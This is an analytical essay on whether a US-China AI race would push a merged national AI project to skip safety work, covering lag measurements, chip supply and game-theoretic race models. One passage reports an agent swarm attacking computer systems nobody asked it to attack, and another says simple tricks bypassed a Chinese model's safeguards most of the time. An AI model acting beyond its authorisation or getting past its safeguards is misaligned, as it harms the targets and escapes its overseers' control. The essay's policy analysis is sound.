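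The original Manhattan Project did not face this problem, because the German government apparently did not suspect that it existed. An AI project on Aschenbrenner's scale would be much harder to hide. By the Commission's rule of thumb, one gigawatt can supply about 750,000 American homes, so a 100-gigawatt cluster would use as much power as about 75 million. But satellites could show Chinese analysts only the buildings and power lines. The analysts would know that the project existed but not how far it had got, and if they planned for the worst case, as McNamara's planners did, they would assume it was close to success.

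Aschenbrenner also saw this danger, writing that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" because each side would have only a short time to disable the other's clusters before falling irreversibly behind. He concluded that the United States should guard its data centres, build a lead of perhaps two years and offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubted that China would wait that long. Chinese leaders would have little reason to attack a data centre, however, unless they came to believe that superintelligence was near.

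Within weeks of the Commission's report, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, ran an article headlined *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance*. The article is poor evidence of what the Chinese government did in response, but it shows how a plan the Commission saw as a precaution could look to China like a bid for supremacy.

### From proposal to policy

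After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration moved faster on deregulation than on any Manhattan Project for AI. According to Fortune (2025), he revoked President Joe Biden's main AI safeguards on his first day and gave his advisers six months to write a new policy, which they called "Winning the Race". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the three executive orders that accompanied it, on political neutrality in AI, exports of American AI and faster construction of infrastructure. These measures help American companies develop AI faster, but the companies still compete with one another.

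In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order put the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories descended from the wartime project, in charge of a shared platform for scientific research. The platform is meant to combine the laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, so that AI can speed up work in fields such as nuclear fusion, new materials and biotechnology. AI companies can take part as partners, but the order does not merge them, give the government control of their most advanced models, or set a goal of building AGI. The mission is a science programme that uses AI, and it resembles Aschenbrenner's plan mainly in invoking the Manhattan Project.

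As of December 2026, no publicly known American project has absorbed or replaced the competing AI companies. Even the government's access to their best models was uncertain for much of the year. In May Trump dropped a draft order on AI and cybersecurity, leaving the question of access open (Axios, 2026). Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since his deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed.

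The historian Adam Tooze thinks the comparison itself is misleading. In October 2026 he wrote a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin whose title translates as "No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project". He objects that the White House uses the wartime name to create urgency and drama while also reassuring people, which gives a sanitised picture of the present danger. He stresses that AI, despite its geopolitical importance, came out of private business, particularly the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

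Kuiken was right that companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb too. Du Pont built and ran Hanford, but it did so because the government asked it to, and it had no market for plutonium. The AI companies started their own race and expect to profit from it, so they would have reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. A government that merged them would take over staff, investors and plans shaped by years of commercial competition. For some time afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much of the new project's haste came from fear of China and how much from the companies' own race.

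## How far behind is China in AI, and how well can outsiders tell?

Researchers who measured the gap in 2026 mostly put the best Chinese AI models between two and eight months behind the best American ones. They can be this precise because Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models, so anyone can test them. It is much harder to find out what the Chinese government wants from AI, and being close behind the United States doesn't prove that China is trying to win.

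### The newest measurements

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The leading American companies keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Several researchers therefore use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States. This stand-in is imperfect because Alibaba has kept some of its Qwen models closed and Amazon now publishes an open model.

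*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure for the gap. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. It scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had since reached 368.

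Other researchers used different tests. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for hacking skills alone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran nine benchmarks on V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How far behind is open-source AI?* places the same model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

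| Period | Comparison | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and US models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 months | CAISI |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
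| September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |

### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they were made on different dates. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model had not changed. Rankings also change quickly. Franzen (2026) reported in late October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index (*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models by 4 December, according to EconoTimes (*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a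 Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

The choice of tests matters more. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on CAISI's. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

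CAISI combined its results by treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. On CAISI's scale GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That means GPT-5.5 should succeed a little over 90 per cent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

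Public tests may overstate a model's ability because its developer can train on the questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Training on the public questions could explain the difference, but the private tests may also measure harder skills. CAISI also gave hacking the same weight as mathematics, so a developer that cares little about hacking will look further behind on its scale.

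Percentages can make the gap look smaller than months do. Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart (summarised in Caixin Global, 2026). But a small difference in scores near the top of a test can mean a large difference in the number of mistakes. On a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, so the Chinese model made two and a half times as many mistakes.

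All these comparisons depend on models that testers can access. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself, but gave it only to selected organisations that defend software. A comparison of public models would have missed it. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, and outsiders don't know which side is withholding more.

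Chinese developers may also have made some of their progress through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did well on general tests, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it much weaker at hacking. In 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best hacking models did so 20 times on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for these uneven results. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking, so a rival would have few good hacking answers to copy.

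If distillation is important, a lag of a few months overstates how fast China could move alone. Distillation copies answers from an existing model, so it can bring a developer close to the leader but not ahead of it.

### What the DeepSeek shock got right and wrong

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. A week later the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

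Some of the alarm was justified. R1 trailed American models by much less than the one or two years that the U.S.-China Commission had cited in 2024. Training it also took only about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years before, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

How close R1 was depends on the method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that a follower's score rarely matches a leader's exactly, so a researcher has to count from the next model above it, count from the next one below it, or fit a trend line. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, released on 12 September 2024) and o1 (142.7, released on 17 December 2024). R1 was therefore 34 days behind counting from o1, 130 days behind counting from o1-mini, and 87 days behind using a straight line between the two.

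The gap then widened. By December 2025 DeepSeek's newest model scored 144.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0 the month before. DeepSeek had gone from about 3 points behind the best American model to about 9. The American frontier was gaining 14 points a year, so 9 points amounted to about eight months. *How far behind are open models?* likewise finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. The shock was a poor guide to the trend because it came when China was unusually close.

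Kimi K3 caused a smaller shock in July 2026. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), analysts said it could narrow the gap to weeks. Raschka later estimated that the model was 95 days behind at release. The British and American institutes published their hacking results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model, whereas American intelligence took nearly four years to correct the forecasts that followed Sputnik.

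### A much wider gap in chips

China is further behind in computing power than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

Chinese factories can't make up the difference soon. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as China's Huawei, and will get 9 times as much computing from each unit of memory. Multiplying the two suggests that Huawei's computing output will be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach about 11 per cent.

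Chinese companies probably could not stay within a few months of the leaders using only domestic chips. Distillation and efficient methods probably help, but so do foreign chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries' data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much computing it rents. Cloud companies may track this, but they don't publish the figure. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies, so the US government may eventually learn more.

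American policy could also narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

### What is Beijing trying to do?

A three-month lag could reflect either a desperate national effort or ordinary commercial competition. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public rhetoric doesn't suggest to them that it aims to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge and writes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is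 "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

China's open models support this view. Zhipu published GLM-5.3, one of the strongest hacking models in the world, for anyone to download, including Americans. A government that expected such models to decide who dominates the world would have good reason to stop companies from giving them away. But China's government could be letting companies publish these models while keeping better ones secret.

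Chinese policy also seems to have other priorities. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, shortages in the industry and Beijing's own policy have led Chinese developers to race "along other axes of progress". The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is consistent with this. Its main targets concern how widely people and businesses use AI, such as 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Caixin Global lists robots and research papers among the areas where China already leads.

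There is a serious case on the other side. Some Chinese companies openly want superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the ultimate goal in September 2025, and Rendall and his co-authors themselves cite an NBC News report from that October that China was starting to talk about it. The Chinese government has great influence over these companies. If it decided to pursue superintelligence as fast as possible, it could start from models only months behind the best.

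The chip shortage makes Chinese behaviour harder to interpret. A country that lacks the chips for an enormous training run will put its effort into robots and applications whether or not it would prefer superintelligence. If Chinese developers got millions more chips, they might change course even if Beijing's goals stayed the same. Official silence also proves little, since the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme.

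These arguments show that China could begin a sprint quickly and that some of its business leaders might welcome one, but not that the government has ordered one. The public evidence of late 2026 favours Rendall and Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading of the present, but it is little help in predicting what China would do in two years' time with more chips or a greater fear of the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel forced to race if the American belief in a race takes hold.

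Chinese analysts face the same puzzle about Washington. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds as if the United States is racing. Yet his government has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do. An analyst in Beijing who planned for the worst case would take the slogan seriously and give little weight to the decision on chips.

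### Who gains from alarm and from reassurance?

AI companies gain from alarm about China when they want government support or lighter regulation. Rendall and his co-authors say much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. Defence agencies can gain too, as the US Air Force did from the missile gap. Writers have a milder incentive, since Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that the claim that China will surely catch up spreads more widely because it is simple.

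Warnings from interested parties can still be accurate. In September 2026 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and they added that the same tricks had failed against Anthropic's own protected models. But their warning about GLM-5.3's abilities was sound. Bogaart and colleagues describe a separate test in which it broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

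Chip sellers have more complicated interests. A company that wants to sell to China gains if Washington believes that Chinese AI is no threat. It also gains if Washington believes that Huawei's chips will soon be as good as American ones, because export controls would then reduce American sales and achieve nothing. It may therefore want to make both arguments. The Council on Foreign Relations rejects the claim that Huawei will soon catch up, calculating that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave its output below half of Nvidia's.

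Chinese officials benefit from reassuring outsiders about China's progress in AI if doing so weakens the case for export controls. Chinese companies have reasons both to play down their progress and to play it up. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders played down how fast the country was catching up, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). But a company looking for customers wants its model to seem as good as the best, and the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro made the model look that way.

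CAISI is not neutral either, since it is part of the US government. But it fixed its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Those precautions make its eight-month figure more credible than DeepSeek's two, though the figure still depends partly on which tests CAISI chose.

### What can outsiders count?

Analysts in 1961 could count Soviet missiles because each needed a large launch site visible from above. AI also needs large buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite photographs to follow one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch judged it was not yet running at full capacity. By May the fans were turning and there were cars outside, and Epoch more than doubled its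 estimate of the site's computing power. After another building opened in August, the estimate reached the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using 170 megawatts.

This is useful evidence about the size of China's effort. Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster would use almost 600 times as much power as Horinger, and China could not build a cluster that large without outsiders noticing.

Estimates of how many chips are inside the buildings are less certain. Epoch infers the number from cooling equipment, company statements and reports of how full the racks are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts each type of chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds, but a chip with poor software may do much less useful work than its peak speed suggests. ChinaTalk also argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power unless the US makes sellers identify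 their customers.

Outsiders still depend on publications, spies and leaks to judge a company's algorithms. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses Huawei's systems and his own company's computing resources. Such leaks can be very informative, but outsiders can't plan on getting them.

On the other hand, outsiders can test China's published models directly, which American analysts could never do with a Soviet missile. For released models, such testing is a better check than the Corona satellites were for missiles. Someone who fears that a newly released Chinese model has overtaken American models can get a fairly good answer within days.

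A satellite search like the one in 1961 could rule out an enormous secret state AI project on Chinese soil. It could miss a smaller one that used better algorithms or rented chips abroad, because a data centre looks the same from above whether it is serving customers or training an unannounced model.

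## If a country had only one AI project, would fear of a rival state bring the pressure back?

The argument that it would has five premises:

1. Merging a country's AI companies into one national project removes the competition between them.
2. A rival state remains outside the merger.
3. The country's leaders believe that this rival is close.
4. They believe that coming second would be intolerable.
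5. They therefore shorten safety work, or declare a model safe before anyone has finished checking it.

No country has put all its AI work into one project, so nobody can test the argument directly. Its least certain claim is that fear of a rival would lead the project to skip safety work. Leaders who fear a rival may also fear the AI, which could lead them to keep the safety work.

### Would a merger end competition at home?

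In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that merging Western projects into one would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and a government could restrain competing companies through regulation without merging them.

Competition can also make companies more careful. They look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their competitors. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

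Amodei has a stake in this account, though he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to cut corners. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is much more worried about the corner-cutting and calls the present race for customers and investors a recipe for the worst outcomes. A merger would remove both the pressure to cut corners and the pressure to be careful, because a single project would have no faster domestic competitor to take its customers and no more careful one to take its recruits.

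### What would a merger do to the American lead?

Hadshar and Davidson think the pressure on the United States to race depends mainly on its lead over China. A country that is far ahead can slow down and still stay ahead. Pooling the computing power of all Western companies could speed up American work and lengthen the lead, which would leave more time for caution at the most dangerous stage.

Several things could cancel out this gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean fewer new ideas. China might try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. It might also merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States had.

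By rough figures, the lead that the United States would gain from merging its AI companies depends heavily on whether China merges its own. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose each country's total is split equally among five companies. Each American company then has about seven times as much as each Chinese one. If only the United States merges its companies, the American project has about 35 times as much as any Chinese company. If China then does the same, the ratio falls back to about seven.

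The effect on security is also uncertain. Thieves would have fewer systems to break into, and the government would probably help to guard them. But a single project would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and with more effort. A lead is worth less if the rival can steal the technology behind it.

Even with a longer lead, the project might not slow down. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it could find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment.

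They call the overall effect on racing with China unclear. Their best guess is that racing would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. They accept that this guess would be wrong if China lacked the computing power to respond, or if the American merger went unusually smoothly. China's chip shortage makes the first possibility more plausible, but Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite it.

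### Who would judge how close the rival was?

China is already a close rival, but merging American AI developers into one project could make American leaders' later judgements of China's progress less reliable. Engineers at several American companies can now test published Chinese models and dispute claims about them. If China merged its developers too, it would have good reason to stop publishing its models. American leaders would then depend much more on secret intelligence, and many of the people best able to interpret it would work for the American project.

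A small change in such an estimate could change whether a government goes ahead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence. Its officials put the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. They think that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they consider as bad as losing control of their own. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk.

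If the officials had put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 8 per cent, the same government would have held back. An official who wanted speed could therefore change the decision by raising this secret estimate a few points, or by lowering the estimated chance of losing control, which would amount to declaring the model safe early. Hadshar and Davidson note that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice.

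General Groves ran both the American bomb project and the search for the German one. Few of his scientists learned what the search found, so few could ask whether Germany was still a reason to hurry.

Officials who want speed can also be right, and a government that dismisses all their warnings may miss a real rival project. James Webb, who ran the American space agency NASA for most of the 1960s, warned that the Soviet Union was building a giant Moon rocket. He could not publish the satellite evidence, and sceptics called the rocket "Webb's giant". NASA's budget was shrinking, so the warning suited him, but the rocket was real, though all four of its launches failed.

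### Would coming second be intolerable?

The case for racing usually assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first would be enough. An AI at level 30 on some capability scale might allow its owner to dominate a state with an AI at level 15, but not one with an AI at level 29. A state slightly behind could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If they are right, a state could survive coming second by a few months.

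Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a related complaint about Amodei's warning of grave danger if China takes the lead in AI. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the warning "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei does not explain how a marginally better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that AI would give a state a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. The advantage would probably have to come from a sudden jump in AI progress, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene to stop it. A sudden jump would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI.

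A leader who thinks coming second would be intolerable therefore also has a strong reason to fear building such an AI carelessly. This weakens the argument that fear of a rival leads to skipped safety work, but only for leaders who take the risk of losing control seriously. A leader can believe that superintelligence would decide who dominates the world and still assume that it will obey its makers.

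### Could the leader spend its lead on safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped that a merged American project would have enough of a lead to slow down for safety. A project two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a fault and still be a year and a half ahead, whereas one of several evenly matched companies would lose its place. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports him, because the leader in that model chooses more safety as its lead grows.

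Katzke and Futerman reply that China might not let the lead grow. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, they think China might attack an American project before it finished. Chinese leaders would have less reason to attack if they thought they could win the race, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no time to spare. China would also keep up if it could steal the American work.

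The reply probably leaves out a middle case, in which a one-year American lead might survive because Chinese leaders either don't know its size or think war with a nuclear power would be worse than coming second. But public measurements from 2026 put the lead at only months, and a six-month stop would use up most or all of it.

### Did Apollo hurry without commercial competitors?

The Apollo programme, which landed Americans on the Moon in 1969, had a foreign rival but no commercial one. President Kennedy proposed it in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, and promised a landing by the end of the decade.

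On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin was filled with pure oxygen and contained a lot of flammable material, and they could not open its inward-opening hatch in time. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. The tight schedule only partly explains the fire. NASA had also filled its earlier spacecraft with pure oxygen without a fire, and had grown used to the risk.

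NASA then flew no astronauts for more than twenty months while it redesigned the spacecraft, although the deadline was less than three years away. So fear of a rival did not prevent a long delay after an accident that everyone could see.

The decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon is better evidence of pressure from the rival. In August 1968 George Low, a senior Apollo manager, proposed that the flight orbit the Moon in December. The Saturn V rocket had never carried a crew, and engines had failed on its latest test flight. The crew would also travel without a lunar lander, whose engine could have served as a backup. American intelligence had been reporting that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon, and in September an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft made the trip and returned.

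But the lander was late, which gave NASA a reason to change the flight whatever the Soviet Union did. NASA also waited for a successful crewed test in Earth orbit that October before making the final decision. Apollo shows that a state project can take extra risks without a commercial competitor, but the rival, the deadline and the late lander all pushed NASA toward taking them.

### Can racing create the rival it fears?

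Advocates of racing often treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If neither state races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because it might not bring a decisive advantage, and the value of racing together from 2 to 1, because of the danger. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint. But a state with any doubt that its rival would hold back would still do better to race, since racing together is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0.

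Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state's own choice affects what its rival does. If the United States races, China may conclude that it must race as well, or that an agreement is hopeless. The fear would then have caused the race that seemed to justify it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race regardless, so they do not say what a state should do in that case.

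The older cases support them only in part. The American missile build-up may have spurred the Soviet one, which suggests that a government can provoke a race. But Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began before Truman's decision and, in Sakharov's view, would have continued without it, so a government may not be able to prevent a race by holding back.

A merger would be an unusually visible provocation. China could dismiss one company's ambitions as business, but it would struggle to see a government takeover of the whole American AI industry that way.

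### When would a state rather hold back?

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expected its rival to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore better when q is above about 11 per cent.

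A government would then need very little trust in its rival. But if racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent, and a false report that China was racing could easily reduce a government's trust below that level. So the result depends heavily on how much leaders expect to gain from winning.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when self-interest would lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each state by an amount C, which can be greater than 1. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins.

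Pausing slows a state down by as much as losing 0.15 of capability. The state that is ahead usually wins, but luck also plays a part, and σ measures how large that part is. If its rival pauses, a state will pause too when

C ≥ pW(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.15 − 1,

where p is its chance of losing if both pause. A similar formula covers a state whose rival races. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

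| Conditions | A mutual pause can last if C is at least | Each state pauses whatever its rival does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, little luck (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the lower threshold. They may both pause or both race between the two thresholds, depending on what each expects the other to do. This middle range is wide in the first row, so two governments could agree that a catastrophe would be far worse than defeat and still race out of mistrust.

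A lead helps the leader but can make the laggard more reckless. Suppose C is 2 and the other values are those in the first row. Evenly matched states could both pause. If one state is ahead by 0.2, it pauses even if its rival races. The laggard races because it would otherwise have little chance of winning. It wins 38 per cent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. That is well below the 15 per cent if both states raced, which supports Aschenbrenner's hope for a larger lead, but it is higher than if both paused.

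The model's "moratorium" also doesn't end the race. When both states pause, one of them still wins and builds a superintelligence, with no risk. The model therefore compares careless development with perfectly careful development. A real government could not count on eliminating the risk by taking more time.

The model used by Roussel and colleagues makes other simplifying assumptions. Each state knows how far ahead or behind it is, and both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Each state is also a single rational actor, although in practice elections and internal rivalries can lead a government to act against the country's long-term interest. The model therefore leaves out mistaken estimates and officials with a stake in the outcome, both of which mattered in the missile gap. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the other side's progress would make a pause easier, but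 it might make a government that planned for the worst case less willing to pause.

They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023 as evidence that the fear of catastrophe is growing. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump later revoked. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence shows wider concern, but it is little guide to what a president would do on hearing that a rival was close.

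### How far did the objections of 2026 rest on China?

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the AI industry to slow down. Amodei was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX publicly supported him. Their companies remained competitors, but an agreement among them to slow down would have eased some of the pressure to race that a merger is supposed to remove.

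Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said the United States could keep its lead under this plan. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

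Trump rejected the idea the next day. Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reports that he told reporters whoever wins with AI wins. He also said the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to 凤凰网's *特朗普拒绝AI巨头放缓呼吁 称保持美国领先地位* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on The Washington Post. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) attributes his position largely to a contest with China.

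But Trump also had objections that had nothing to do with China. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen, according to Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026). According to Garekar, his allies called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to slow down even without a rival, so we can't tell from these remarks how much of his opposition came from fear of China.

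Aschenbrenner expected a country that was ahead to use some of its lead for safety, but Trump, in his remark about the lead, treated being ahead as a reason to keep going. If a president took Trump's view of a single national project, a longer lead would not make the people running it more careful.

Opinion outside the government was also divided. The headline of Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) states the objection about China plainly. Karpf objected for a domestic reason. He doubted that the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning.

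China's commerce ministry attacked the essay too, Stan reported. Officials in Beijing could easily see a plan to slow American AI while denying China chips as a plan to stay ahead. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expected AI to match his skills within a year. Liu kept working on AI because other companies would continue without him, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One blog post is little evidence of Chinese policy, but it shows that distrust of a foreign competitor can motivate people on both sides, and that the competitor can be a company.

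Fear of China limits how far even Amodei, a leading advocate of slowing down, will go. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents.

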